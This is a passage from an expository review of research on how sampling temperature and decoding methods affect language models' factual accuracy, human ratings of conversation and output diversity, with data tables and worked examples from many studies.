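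*Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Kabakuş tested three small models, Gemma 2B, Phi-3 Mini and Mistral 7B, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. The wording of the instructions affected the scores more than temperature did. But the scores measured how closely an answer resembled a reference answer, in words or in meaning, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is true. One of the scores, token-level F1, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the false answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.83 and the true answer "It is Canberra" scores 0.44. The best average F1 for any instruction style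 was only 0.19, so the experiment could easily have missed a real change in accuracy.

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, explicitly disputed Renze and Guven's conclusion and found that accuracy fell steadily in every model as temperature rose. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions from three datasets, and gave the models no documents to consult. Each model answered 1,000 questions per dataset, ten times each, at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The two Llama models lost the most, in some cases more than 60% of their accuracy, while GPT-4o-mini and the largest Qwen model lost less.

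However, Fastowski and colleagues wanted to measure how firmly a model holds a fact it knows, so they kept only the questions that each model answered correctly at T = 0. Every model therefore started at 100%, and its score could only go down. In the previous section's example, where greedy decoding was right on 70% of questions, this would mean testing only that 70% and leaving out the questions on which the correct answer ranked second. The result therefore can't show whether a higher temperature lowers accuracy on an ordinary set of questions, which is what Renze and Guven measured.

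Fastowski and colleagues found that as temperature rose, accuracy fell least for answers that were numbers or places and most for names of people. They suggest that this is because a year often takes a single token while a name takes several, and each extra token adds another chance of error. They also capped answers at five tokens, so some of the failures at high temperatures may be answers that started with a stray word and hit the limit before they were complete.

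### Wrong answers that come back

Fastowski and colleagues left out the questions that a model gets wrong under greedy decoding, the ones where more randomness could help. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at some of these in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked five post-trained models 22,267 factual questions under greedy decoding and picked out the confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. They then took a random 1,000 of these errors from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and asked each question ten more times at several temperatures.

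| Temperature | Mistral: same false answer | Mistral: true answer | Qwen: same false answer | Qwen: true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

At T = 0.7, a common setting for chatbots, both models repeated the same false answer about 70% of the time. Nearly four in five of their other answers were also wrong. Adding top-p at 0.9 changed these figures by less than one percentage point. The models repeated the false answer less often at T = 1, which Huang and colleagues attribute to incoherent text rather than recovery of the truth. In their data, though, the true answer was still rare at T = 1 but appeared almost twice as often as at T = 0.7, which suggests a little recovery.

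Sampling seldom found the true answer because the models ranked it so low. On questions about obscure subjects, the median rank of the true answer's first token was 42nd in Mistral and 16th in Qwen. On better-known subjects, it was 6th and 5th. On average, the true answer's logit was about 10 points below the top token's. By the odds formula, a 10-point gap makes the top token about 22,000 times as likely as the true answer's token at T = 1, and about 800 times as likely at T = 1.5. The true answers that did appear presumably came mostly from questions where the gap was much smaller.

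Huang and colleagues resampled only confident errors, which made up 11% of Mistral's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen's. These are the wrong answers most likely to be repeated on resampling. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.4 would change much more often, so the results don't show how often a higher temperature corrects wrong answers in general.

### Answers drawn from a document

Many businesses supply documents and use models to answer questions about them. An error in this setting is a failure of faithfulness to the documents, since the model doesn't need to recall the facts from training.

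In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about 100 excerpts from Wikipedia. They also made ten altered versions of each excerpt, with invented names, dates and numbers, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. To check whether their main findings depended on greedy decoding, they ran two models at three temperatures and averaged three runs at each temperature above zero.

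| Model and documents | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, real facts | 69.7% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B, invented facts | 66.5% | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, real facts | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, invented facts | 88.8% | 88.7% | 88.1% |

Accuracy fell at each step in all four rows, so the effect may well be real, but it is tiny. Qwen3.5-27B gave about one more wrong answer per 150 questions at T = 1 than at T = 0.

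*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest experiment on temperature in answering questions about documents. Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each. A program generated a database of made-up facts and used templates to write documents from it, so the correct answers were known in advance and no model had to grade the models' answers. The sets of documents ranged from about 32,000 to about 200,000 tokens. Some questions asked about people or things not in the documents, and any specific answer to these counted as a fabrication.

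With the shortest documents, a model's accuracy at its best and worst temperatures differed by a median of about 2 percentage points. For a few models, including the very large Llama 3.1 405B, the difference was 8 or 9 points. Accuracy differed by over 70 points between the best and worst models, so the choice of model mattered far more than the temperature.

Roig compared four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. T = 0 gave the highest accuracy in 54 combinations and the lowest rate of fabrication in 42. If temperature made no difference, T = 0 would have the lowest rate of fabrication in only about 22 or 23. T = 0 was also the setting that most often gave the least fabrication, unless a single higher temperature did so in nearly all of the other 48. Roig concludes from the fabrication results that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination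 for most models, but this compares T = 0 with the three higher temperatures combined. In DeepSeek V3.1, one of the better models, fabrication on documents of 128,000 tokens rose from 7.7% at T = 0 to 9.8% at T = 1.

Even that difference is hard to interpret for a single model, because at T = 0 another model's fabrication rate was 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on a second server of the same type.

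Roig's stronger argument against greedy decoding is that it sometimes prevents a model from finishing. With documents of 128,000 tokens or more, some models got stuck repeating themselves until they reached the length limit, up to 48 times as often at T = 0 as at T = 1. So the repetition seen in older models under greedy decoding still occurs in much newer ones when the documents are long.

Smaller experiments mostly show no clear trend between temperatures of 0 and 1. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a system that looked up relevant material before answering was tested at six temperatures, and its factual score ranged only from 0.972 (at T = 0.7) to 0.985 (at T = 0.3). In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' similarity to the reference answers changed by only 0.01 or 0.02. The exception was Falcon-7B,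 an older model, whose similarity fell from 0.60 at T = 0 to 0.47 at T = 1 on one dataset.

*Grounded Optimization* (2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be. GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents, and a program looked for false or misplaced details. Over what works out to be 25 rewrites, the program found more errors at T = 0 (62) than at T = 1 (45). With safeguards switched on, the order reversed, with 3 errors at T = 0 and 6 at T = 1. Error counts varied so much from one document to the next that neither difference means much.

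### Above a temperature of 1

Renze and Guven tested one model, GPT-3.5, at temperatures above 1. Its accuracy on the 100 questions began to drop quickly and reached zero at about T = 1.6, by which point its text was incoherent.

The drop is sudden because there are so many unlikely tokens. Suppose the right token's logit is 20 points higher than that of each of 128,000 irrelevant tokens. At T = 1, the irrelevant tokens have a combined probability of 0.03%, so one would turn up about once in 4,000 tokens. Their share rises to 0.7% at T = 1.2, 17% at T = 1.5 and 85% at T = 2. At 17%, about one word in six is irrelevant, and the text is already close to gibberish. If the gap is 25 points, the share at T = 1.5 is only 0.7%, so a model that separates good tokens from bad ones more sharply can tolerate a higher temperature.

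Top-p delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. With p = 0.9 and a gap of 20 points, it removes every irrelevant token at T = 1.2, because the right token alone has more than 90% of the probability. At T = 1.5 the right token has only 83%, so top-p keeps about 53,000 irrelevant ones to reach 90%, and the program picks one of these 8% of the time.

Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, found that larger models maintained their performance at higher temperatures than smaller ones. They tested twelve open-weight models with 1 to 80 billion parameters at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with top-p at 0.9, and asked each question three times. The tests covered causal reasoning, creativity, learning from examples in the prompt, following instructions, translation and summarization.

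The pattern was clearest in following instructions, where temperature made little difference up to 1.0. Small models (up to 4 billion parameters) then got abruptly worse between 1.0 and 1.3, medium ones (6 to 13 billion) between 1.3 and 1.6, and large ones (40 billion or more) between 1.6 and 1.9. In summarization, the large models' scores varied by less than 5% over the whole temperature range. Translation suffered most, and even large models' scores varied by up to 77%. Medium and large models did slightly better at causal reasoning at a temperature of 1.3 than at lower temperatures.

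None of the six tests measures whether a model remembers facts. GPT-3.5, by then an old model, graded three of them, and the summarization score counted words shared with a human summary. So the results are better evidence of the temperature at which models stop working properly than of how many false statements they make at lower temperatures.

### Why the studies disagree

Fastowski and colleagues found a steady decline and Renze and Guven found almost none, but both results could be true of the same model. As the previous section showed, raising the temperature makes some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. Suppose greedy decoding gets 70% of questions right, and that at T = 1 the model gets 3% of those wrong and 4% of the others right. It loses 2.1 percentage points of accuracy and gains 1.2, for a net loss of 0.9. Fastowski and colleagues measured only the losses, and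 Huang and colleagues measured only the gains on one kind of error. Studies that use every question measure the net change, which can be close to zero even when many answers change.

The findings also depend on the range of temperatures tested. Renze and Guven's main comparison stopped at 1, while Fastowski and colleagues went up to 2 and found the largest losses at the high end. Results up to T = 1 are therefore weak evidence about T = 1.5, and a correlation calculated over the whole range, like those Li and colleagues report, may mostly reflect the collapse at the highest temperatures.

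Another reason is the mix of questions. Temperature has little effect when a model gives nearly all the probability to one answer, right or wrong, and most of Renze and Guven's questions had scores close to 0% or 100%. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) proves a related result for systems that draw several answers and need only one to be right. With K draws, the sampling settings matter most for questions that the model gets right about once in K tries. For example, if a change of temperature raises the chance of a correct answer on each draw from 10% to 15%, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten draws rises from 65% to 80%. If the chance on each draw rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, the chance in ten draws rises only from 1.0% to 1.5%.

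Post-training probably explains much of the difference between the 2022 results and the recent ones. Huang and colleagues asked models the same questions before and after post-training. Mistral-7B made 97 confident errors before and 1,366 after. They also measured the entropy of the first token of each answer, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. In one series of Mistral-7B versions, entropy fell from 3.1 to 2.0 after the first stage of post-training and to 0.7 after the second. The models that Lee and colleagues tested had no post-training, so they presumably spread their probability widely, and sampling could produce many different wrong names. In a post-trained model, the top token often has so much of the probability that sampling at a temperature of 1 changes few answers, whether true or false.

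Even a small effect could matter in a long answer. Moving from T = 0 to T = 1 raised Qwen3.5-27B's error rate on questions about real facts by 0.7 percentage points. If the chance of error rose by the same amount for each fact in a longer answer, and errors were independent, an answer that states thirty facts would contain at least one additional error about 19% of the time. Errors in long answers tend to cluster, so the true figure could be different. The recent experiments that found almost no effect used questions with short answers, so they don't show how much temperature affects the accuracy of a long report or biography.

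## Do people prefer conversation produced with more randomness?

People prefer more randomness only up to a point. In experiments with older models, they disliked both extremes, since text produced with no randomness tended to be repetitive and text from pure sampling tended to be incoherent. Between these extremes, raters of short passages usually preferred less randomness. A chatbot that used no randomness also beat one that used some. In conversations about facts, sampling made replies less generic but added unsupported statements, though it added almost none in the largest model of a 2025 comparison.

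### Why the most probable text reads badly

Holtzman and colleagues measured the quality of GPT-2's writing under different settings. They gave the 762-million-parameter version the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each setting. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of text | Typical token probability | Repetitive passages | HUSE score |
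|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 8% | 0.3% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 67% | 73.7% | – |
| Beam search (width 16) | 68% | 28.9% | – |
| Top-k (40), T = 0.7 | 29% | 8.9% | 0.08 |
| Top-k (40) | 15% | 0.8% | 0.19 |
| T = 0.9 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.79 |
| Top-p (0.95) | 8% | 0.4% | 0.97 |
| Top-k (640) | 7% | 0.3% | 0.94 |
| Pure sampling | 4% | 0.2% | 0.67 |

The second column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that GPT-2 assigned to the tokens in each kind of text. Human writers regularly chose words to which GPT-2 assigned low probabilities, while greedy decoding and beam search almost never did. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this unpredictability is a property of human language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious.

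Another reason is that a text made up entirely of the most likely words can be more probable than any other single text and still look nothing like ordinary writing. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, for example, the most likely single sequence of 100 flips is all heads. But anyone who saw it would suspect a trick, because a normal sequence has about 40 tails.

Loops form because each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 for nearly every phrase they tried, including random ones. Greedy decoding can't leave a loop once the repeated phrase is the most likely continuation, but sampling can leave at any token. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a 95% chance of continuing the loop, sampling repeats the whole sentence only 36% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that 36% to 95%, assuming a single alternative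 at each step, so a low temperature can bring back much of the problem. In the experiment, repetition rose sharply at temperatures below 0.9.

Wider beams produced less repetition, but largely because the passages got shorter. At widths of 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop without writing anything.

### Resembling human text and pleasing readers

The last column of the table gives scores from HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), which measures how closely a model's text resembles human text in both quality and diversity. A simple classifier labels each passage as human or model text using only the probability the model gives it and people's judgments of how typical it seems. The score is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means the classifier does no better than guessing. Holtzman and colleagues collected 20 judgments on each of 200 passages per method. Top-p with p = 0.95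 scored highest, and top-k with k = 640 was close behind.

HUSE doesn't measure which text people like best. Top-k with k = 40 scored only 0.19, but its tokens were typically almost twice as probable as those in human text, so the classifier could have recognised it as generated even if readers were happy with it. Truncation also lowers scores, because human writers sometimes use tokens that a truncated method can never produce. Top-k and top-p at first scored nearly zero for this reason, even though people favoured them. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed in 10% of the original probabilities before scoring these methods, so the published scores are for slightly more random text than the methods normally produce.

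Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, first had 146 crowd workers rate the quality of 100 GPT-2 passages that ranged from very improbable to very probable. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, a pattern they call the "likelihood trap". The turning point was a log probability of about −58. For a passage of 30 tokens, the length used in their main experiment, that is a typical token probability of 14%. Passages more probable than this tended to repeat themselves or copy the prompt. Fewer than 0.5% of the passages GPT-2 produced under pure sampling were that probable, so the trap mainly affects methods that search for likely text.

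In the main experiment, GPT-2 continued the first 20 words of 48 texts under 20 combinations of method and setting. Workers saw five continuations at a time and graded each from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Zhang and colleagues turned the grades into more than 38,000 paired comparisons, in which the higher-rated passage scored +1 and the other −1. Pure sampling came last among the standard methods. Reducing the randomness tended to improve the ratings, whether through temperature, top-k or top-p. At equal levels of diversity, the methods got similar ratings over a wide range of levels, but at low diversity top-p did best, followed by top-k and then temperature.

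The length of the passages could explain the apparent conflict with the repetition that Holtzman and colleagues found at low randomness. A loop that ruins 200 tokens may barely have started after 30. The ratings were noisy. Only 136 of 550 workers passed a qualifying test, and those who passed agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But two groups of workers who rated the same 150 tasks both preferred top-p to top-k and temperature, and both strongly disliked pure sampling.

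People's ratings of a passage depend on more than its total probability. When Zhang and colleagues paired passages produced at T = 0.7 with passages from pure sampling that had the same total probability, raters preferred the ones produced at T = 0.7, possibly because pure sampling mixes very predictable words with an occasional bizarre one that can spoil the passage. A new method that adjusted the probabilities of whole passages, instead of single tokens, also did worse than all the others, even though it discarded passages in the likelihood trap.

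Zhang and colleagues propose judging a decoding method by Q + λH, where Q is the average human rating, H is the entropy of the model's outputs (a measure of their diversity) and λ is how much diversity matters for the task. They suggest a high λ for open-ended conversation, because a chatbot that always says "I don't know" is tedious. But a person who asks a question once sees only one reply and can't tell how much others would have differed. Variety matters to that person only if it appears within the conversation or in later ones.

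### Chatbots with and without sampling

Two chatbots from 2020 took opposite approaches to decoding. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Meena sampled 20 complete replies at T = 0.88 and sent the one the model gave the highest probability, a method called sample-and-rank. When Meena was asked why it liked the ocean, beam search produced ten slight variations on two replies, such as "I don't like the ocean, I love it." The sampled replies mentioned snorkeling, big waves and fish.

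To score the chatbot, crowd workers first decided whether each reply made sense in context. If it did, they decided whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis" but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. The final score is the average of the two percentages. Without the second question, dull replies would score too well. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, compared with 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT chatbot. None of the program's replies were specific, so its final score was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

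Choosing the most probable of 20 random replies scored about 10 percentage points higher than sending a single random one. Choosing from 400 made replies less sensible than choosing from 20 and added little specificity. Drawing more replies brings the choice closer to the most probable reply of all, so this result resembles the likelihood trap, since moving toward likely replies helped at first and then hurt.

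In free conversations with crowd workers, Meena scored 72% with these settings, and human volunteers who talked to each other scored 86%. Switching to top-k with k = 40 at T = 1 raised Meena's score to 74%. Even with sampling, about a third of Meena's conversations became repetitive toward the end. For example, the chatbot said several times that it would love to go to Japan. Adiwardana and colleagues added a rule that discarded replies too similar to earlier ones, which raised the score to 79%. The rule improved the score more than the change in sampling settings did.

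Facebook's BlenderBot used beam search, with no sampling. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* that earlier comparisons underrated beam search because its replies were too short. People found very short replies dull and very long ones rambling. BlenderBot therefore had a minimum reply length. It also blocked any sequence of three tokens that had already appeared in the reply or the conversation. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), which builds on the same system, lists a beam width of 10 and a minimum length of 20 tokens as settings that worked well.

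Raters chose BlenderBot over Meena 75% of the time when asked which was more engaging and 65% of the time when asked which seemed more human. This shows that people can enjoy talking to a chatbot that makes no random choices, provided its replies are long enough and don't repeat themselves. It doesn't prove that beam search is better than sampling, because the two chatbots also differed in their training. Roller and colleagues acknowledge that BlenderBot still overused common phrases and stuck to simple language.

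### Interest and accuracy in the same conversation

Knowledge-grounded dialogue is a better test of the tradeoff between randomness and accuracy than small talk, which may contain few facts to get wrong. In this task, a chatbot has access to facts or documents that it should use in its replies, so raters can check whether the replies are accurate.

Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Path Hunter*, trained GPT-2 on conversations about subjects such as books and films, and supplied it with relevant facts. For each of five decoding settings, three people assessed each of 300 replies. They marked a reply as unsupported if it went beyond the supplied facts or combined them wrongly. In one example, the model credited Roald Dahl with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, both by H. G. Wells. Raters classed the remaining replies as either supported by the facts or generic, such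 as "I don't know about that".

| Setting | Unsupported | Supported | Generic | Unsupported, leaving out generic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.3% | 69.0% | 9.7% | 23.6% |
| Beam search | 25.7% | 68.0% | 6.3% | 27.4% |
| Top-p (0.9) | 31.7% | 64.7% | 3.7% | 32.9% |
| Top-p (0.5) | 33.0% | 59.9% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| Top-k (20) | 40.3% | 55.0% | 4.7% | 42.3% |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that more diverse replies come with more hallucination. Compared with greedy decoding, top-p at 0.9 produced 6 percentage points fewer generic replies but 10 points more unsupported ones. Greedy decoding's extra generic replies, which can hardly be unsupported, explain little of this gap, as the last column shows. Greedy decoding also produced the most replies that were both specific and supported.

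Top-p at 0.5 did no better than top-p at 0.9, even though it is less random. With 300 replies per setting, chance could easily explain the difference between these two settings, but probably not the gap between greedy decoding and top-p. The training data may have made matters worse, because 55% of its human replies mentioned people or things that the supplied facts did not cover.

Experiments on dialogue about images had similar results. In *Are Current Decoding Strategies Capable of Facing the Challenges of Visual Dialogue?* (2022), pure sampling and top-k reduced repetition and widened the vocabulary, partly because the model mentioned things unrelated to the image. The top-p setting with the highest accuracy also had the fewest hallucinations and the most repetition.

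Unlike Dziri and colleagues, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) asked whether people enjoyed the replies, in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, but they varied how the chatbot looked up information, not how it decoded. Their system was based on BART, a language model from Facebook, and could search Wikipedia before replying. Researchers from the same laboratory rated 100 replies from each version. The table shows some of the results. RAG-Token, RAG-Turn and FiD-RAG are different ways of combining the passages found.

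| Version | Engaging | Contains a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 85.5% | 68.2% |
| RAG-Turn (Doc-Only) | 85.0% | 21.0% |
| RAG-Token, 5 passages | 77.4% | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token, 25 passages | 81.9% | 21.5% |
| FiD-RAG, 5 passages | 78.0% | 7.9% |
| FiD-RAG, 25 passages | 81.4% | 19.8% |

Letting the chatbot search removed more than two thirds of the replies with errors, and one version achieved this while staying about as engaging as before. Shuster and colleagues conclude that improving accuracy doesn't seem to make the chatbot worse at conversation. Among the eight versions that could search, however, the more engaging ones tended to make more errors, with a correlation of about 0.66. This correlation is only suggestive, because each engagement score has a margin of error of around 8 points.

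Shuster and colleagues also compared decoding methods using Knowledge F1, an automatic score of how many words a reply shares with the passage a human speaker used at the same point. In one FiD-RAG version, the score fell from 27.8 with beam search to 23.5 with top-p at 0.3 and 20.2 with top-p at 0.9. Across the versions that people had rated, a higher Knowledge F1 went with fewer errors (a correlation of −0.95) but less engaging replies (−0.66). These correlations are weak evidence about sampling because they come from differences in how the chatbot searched. If they also hold when only the decoding changes, sampling would make this chatbot more engaging but less accurate.

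### Post-trained models

None of these chatbots had the kind of post-training that current assistants receive. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) repeated the comparison with six post-trained open-weight models. Each model received a passage of background knowledge and continued a conversation from FaithDial, a set of dialogues in which the human replies stick to the passage. The table compares greedy decoding with top-k at k = 50.

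| Model | Judged faithful, greedy | Judged faithful, top-k | Creative use, greedy | Creative use, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.9% | 75.3% | 30.0 | 34.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 87.0% | 41.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 91.5% | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.5% | 85.4% | 37.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 88.7% | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.9% | 91.6% | 39.3 | 43.8 |

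Sampling made every model less faithful, but by very different amounts. In the three Qwen models, the loss shrank from 5.1 percentage points in the smallest to 0.3 in the largest. The gain in "creative use" shrank much less, from 8.3 points to 4.5. By these measures, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, got more than half of the smallest model's benefit from sampling while losing almost no faithfulness.

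Both measures are automatic, and readers may not care about the second. It is higher for replies that draw on the passage without copying long stretches of it. Suppose a 20-word reply shares ten words with the passage. The reply scores 22 if those words form one continuous phrase. If they are scattered one by one, it scores 71, whether it paraphrases the passage well or is muddled.

Yang and colleagues also asked five people to compare replies from Llama 2 7B, but only between their own method, which involves no random draws, and each existing one. For naturalness, raters favoured the new method over greedy decoding by 1.5 to 1 and over top-p by 1.9 to 1. These results give no sign that top-p sounded more natural than greedy decoding, although a direct comparison could come out differently. Llama 2 7B was also the model in which sampling reduced faithfulness the most. A later section covers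 the disputed human evaluation of min-p.

Repetition in greedy text seems to be much less of a problem in later models than it was in GPT-2. Size alone appears to help. The largest model that Lee and colleagues tested had a repetition rate of about 16%, compared with 74% for GPT-2, although the two experiments used different prompts. In Yang and colleagues' data, greedy replies had only slightly less varied wording than sampled ones, which would be surprising if many of the greedy replies contained loops. But Roig's experiment with long documents showed that the problem has not disappeared.

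### Do raters notice false statements?

If raters overlook errors, they can rate a setting that produces lively but false replies higher than one that produces plain, accurate ones. Workers rating Meena were told to mark a reply as not making sense if anything in it was factually wrong. But they were supposed to rely on common sense, which wouldn't reveal a wrong date or a misattributed book.

Asking whether replies were specific may even have rewarded invention. In one exchange about favourite islands, Meena said it had been to Fiji and called it the most beautiful place it had ever seen. Adiwardana and colleagues list this reply as both sensible and specific, although it could be true only if a person said it. One of the sampled replies about the ocean likewise mentioned a move to Hawaii and a degree course in marine biology.

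Raters who know the facts may still find a false reply engaging. The researchers who rated Shuster and colleagues' chatbot could see the knowledge behind the original human reply. They rated 85.5% of the replies from the version without search as engaging and found errors in 68.2%. If both figures cover the same replies, at least 54% were both engaging and wrong. One false reply from this version was that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams.

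This can distort a comparison. Suppose one setting produces 70 specific replies out of 100, 10 of them with an error, and a more random setting produces 80, 25 of them with an error. Raters approve of every specific reply unless they notice an error in it. If they notice one error in five, they approve of 68 replies from the first setting and 75 from the second. If they notice every error, they approve of 60 and 55. The more accurate setting gets more approvals only if raters notice more than two thirds of the errors.

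Ratings of "overall quality" are therefore weak evidence about sampling when the conversation depends on facts, and the same concern applies to leaderboards based on users' preferences. Dziri and colleagues avoided much of the problem by giving raters the relevant facts and asking whether those facts supported each reply. Their raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters judging whether Meena's replies made sense agreed less, with an alpha of 0.42.

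## Does a higher temperature make current chatbots more varied?

A higher temperature adds little to the range of ideas in a current chatbot's answers. When researchers gave leading chatbots the same open-ended request ten times at T = 1, they typically got two or three answers that differed in substance. Much higher temperatures tend to damage the text before they add many more distinct answers. Asking for several answers in one prompt produces far more variety.

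### Three ways to measure variety

The simplest measures of variety count repeated words or phrases. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. For example, "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain eight words, five of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.63. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow like water" score 1, the maximum, although they express the same idea.

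Other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces from each text. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Researchers often report diversity as 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs. This measure handles paraphrases better than counting phrases does, but shared topic and format also raise the similarity, so two quite different answers to one prompt can score as similar.

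The third approach is to count the answers that differ in substance. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, treat two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. They labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to make the same judgment. On the remaining 100 pairs, the model agreed with their labels 79% of the time according to the main text, or 71% according to an appendix. This measure comes closest to diversity of content, but the counts are approximate.

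### How post-training narrows the choice

Post-training usually includes a stage in which people compare answers and developers train the model towards the ones those people prefer. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Kirk and colleagues (2023) as part of the evidence that this training concentrates probability on a few answers and reduces diversity.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured in *Verbalized Sampling* how much diversity was lost at each training stage of Tulu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 70B. When the model continued poems, the embedding-based diversity of its output was 45.4% after pretraining, 20.8% after training on example answers, and 10.8% after training on preferences.

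Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute much of the narrowing to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. To look for this bias, the researchers examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness.

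Their theory treats the reward for an answer y as its true quality r(y) plus α log π(y), where π(y) is the answer's probability under the pretrained model and α is the strength of the raters' bias. Preference training maximizes this reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the pretrained model. At the optimum, the new probability of y is proportional to

π(y)^γ × exp(r(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

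The estimates of α from two pretrained models were 0.57 and 0.65. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which favours typical answers even when others are just as good. Suppose three equally good jokes have pretrained probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With γ = 3, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If post-training multiplied every logit by γ, raising the temperature to T = γ would restore the pretrained probabilities exactly. In practice, post-training changes some logits much more than others, and temperature can't undo these uneven changes because it scales every logit by the same factor.

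For example, suppose that after "Time is a", a model gives "river" a probability of 99% and "thief" 1%. Considering only those two words, the probability of "thief" rises to 4.5% at T = 1.5 and 9% at T = 2. In the earlier example, irrelevant tokens made up 85% of draws at T = 2, so the text could be gibberish even though "river" was still about ten times as likely as "thief". Truncation can remove the irrelevant tokens, and the next section covers rules designed to do this at high temperatures.

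Researchers disagree about which part of post-training matters most. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) blame the penalty rather than the raters, because it makes the model give majority opinions too much weight. They split the penalty into two parts that developers can adjust separately, and report that this balances diversity and quality better than temperature alone. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers separating the user's words from the chatbot's also narrow the output, even at high temperatures.

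Some evidence suggests that preference training does not always make answers less varied. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), it did not reduce the number of substantively different answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and sometimes increased that number. However, the experiment began with the version that Meta had already post-trained, so much of the narrowing may have happened before the first measurement.

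### Temperature and storytelling

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, with top-k at 50. They generated 100 stories at each temperature and compared them with the story from greedy decoding. The wording diverged from the greedy story even at low temperatures, but stories from high temperatures were seldom much further from it in meaning than stories from low ones.

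They then asked 36 people to rate five of 31 stories each. Raters judged how novel and typical each story was compared with the greedy one, how well its parts fitted together, and how hard it was to follow. On a five-point scale, novelty rose by 0.31 points for each unit of temperature, and difficulty by 0.24. Going from T = 0 to T = 2 would make a story about 0.6 points more novel and 0.5 points harder to follow, with a margin of error of about half a point on each. Temperature had no clear effect on how typical the stories were or how well their parts fitted together.

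Peeperkorn and colleagues call temperature's link with novelty weak and its link with incoherence moderate. These labels are based on how much of the variation in ratings their statistical model explained, including variation due to differences between raters. The ratings don't show that incoherence rose faster than novelty, although *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) states in a general overview of the field that it did. The study is also small and old, with one prompt and one model from 2023. Top-k sampling presumably kept the stories readable at T = 2.

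### How many different answers?

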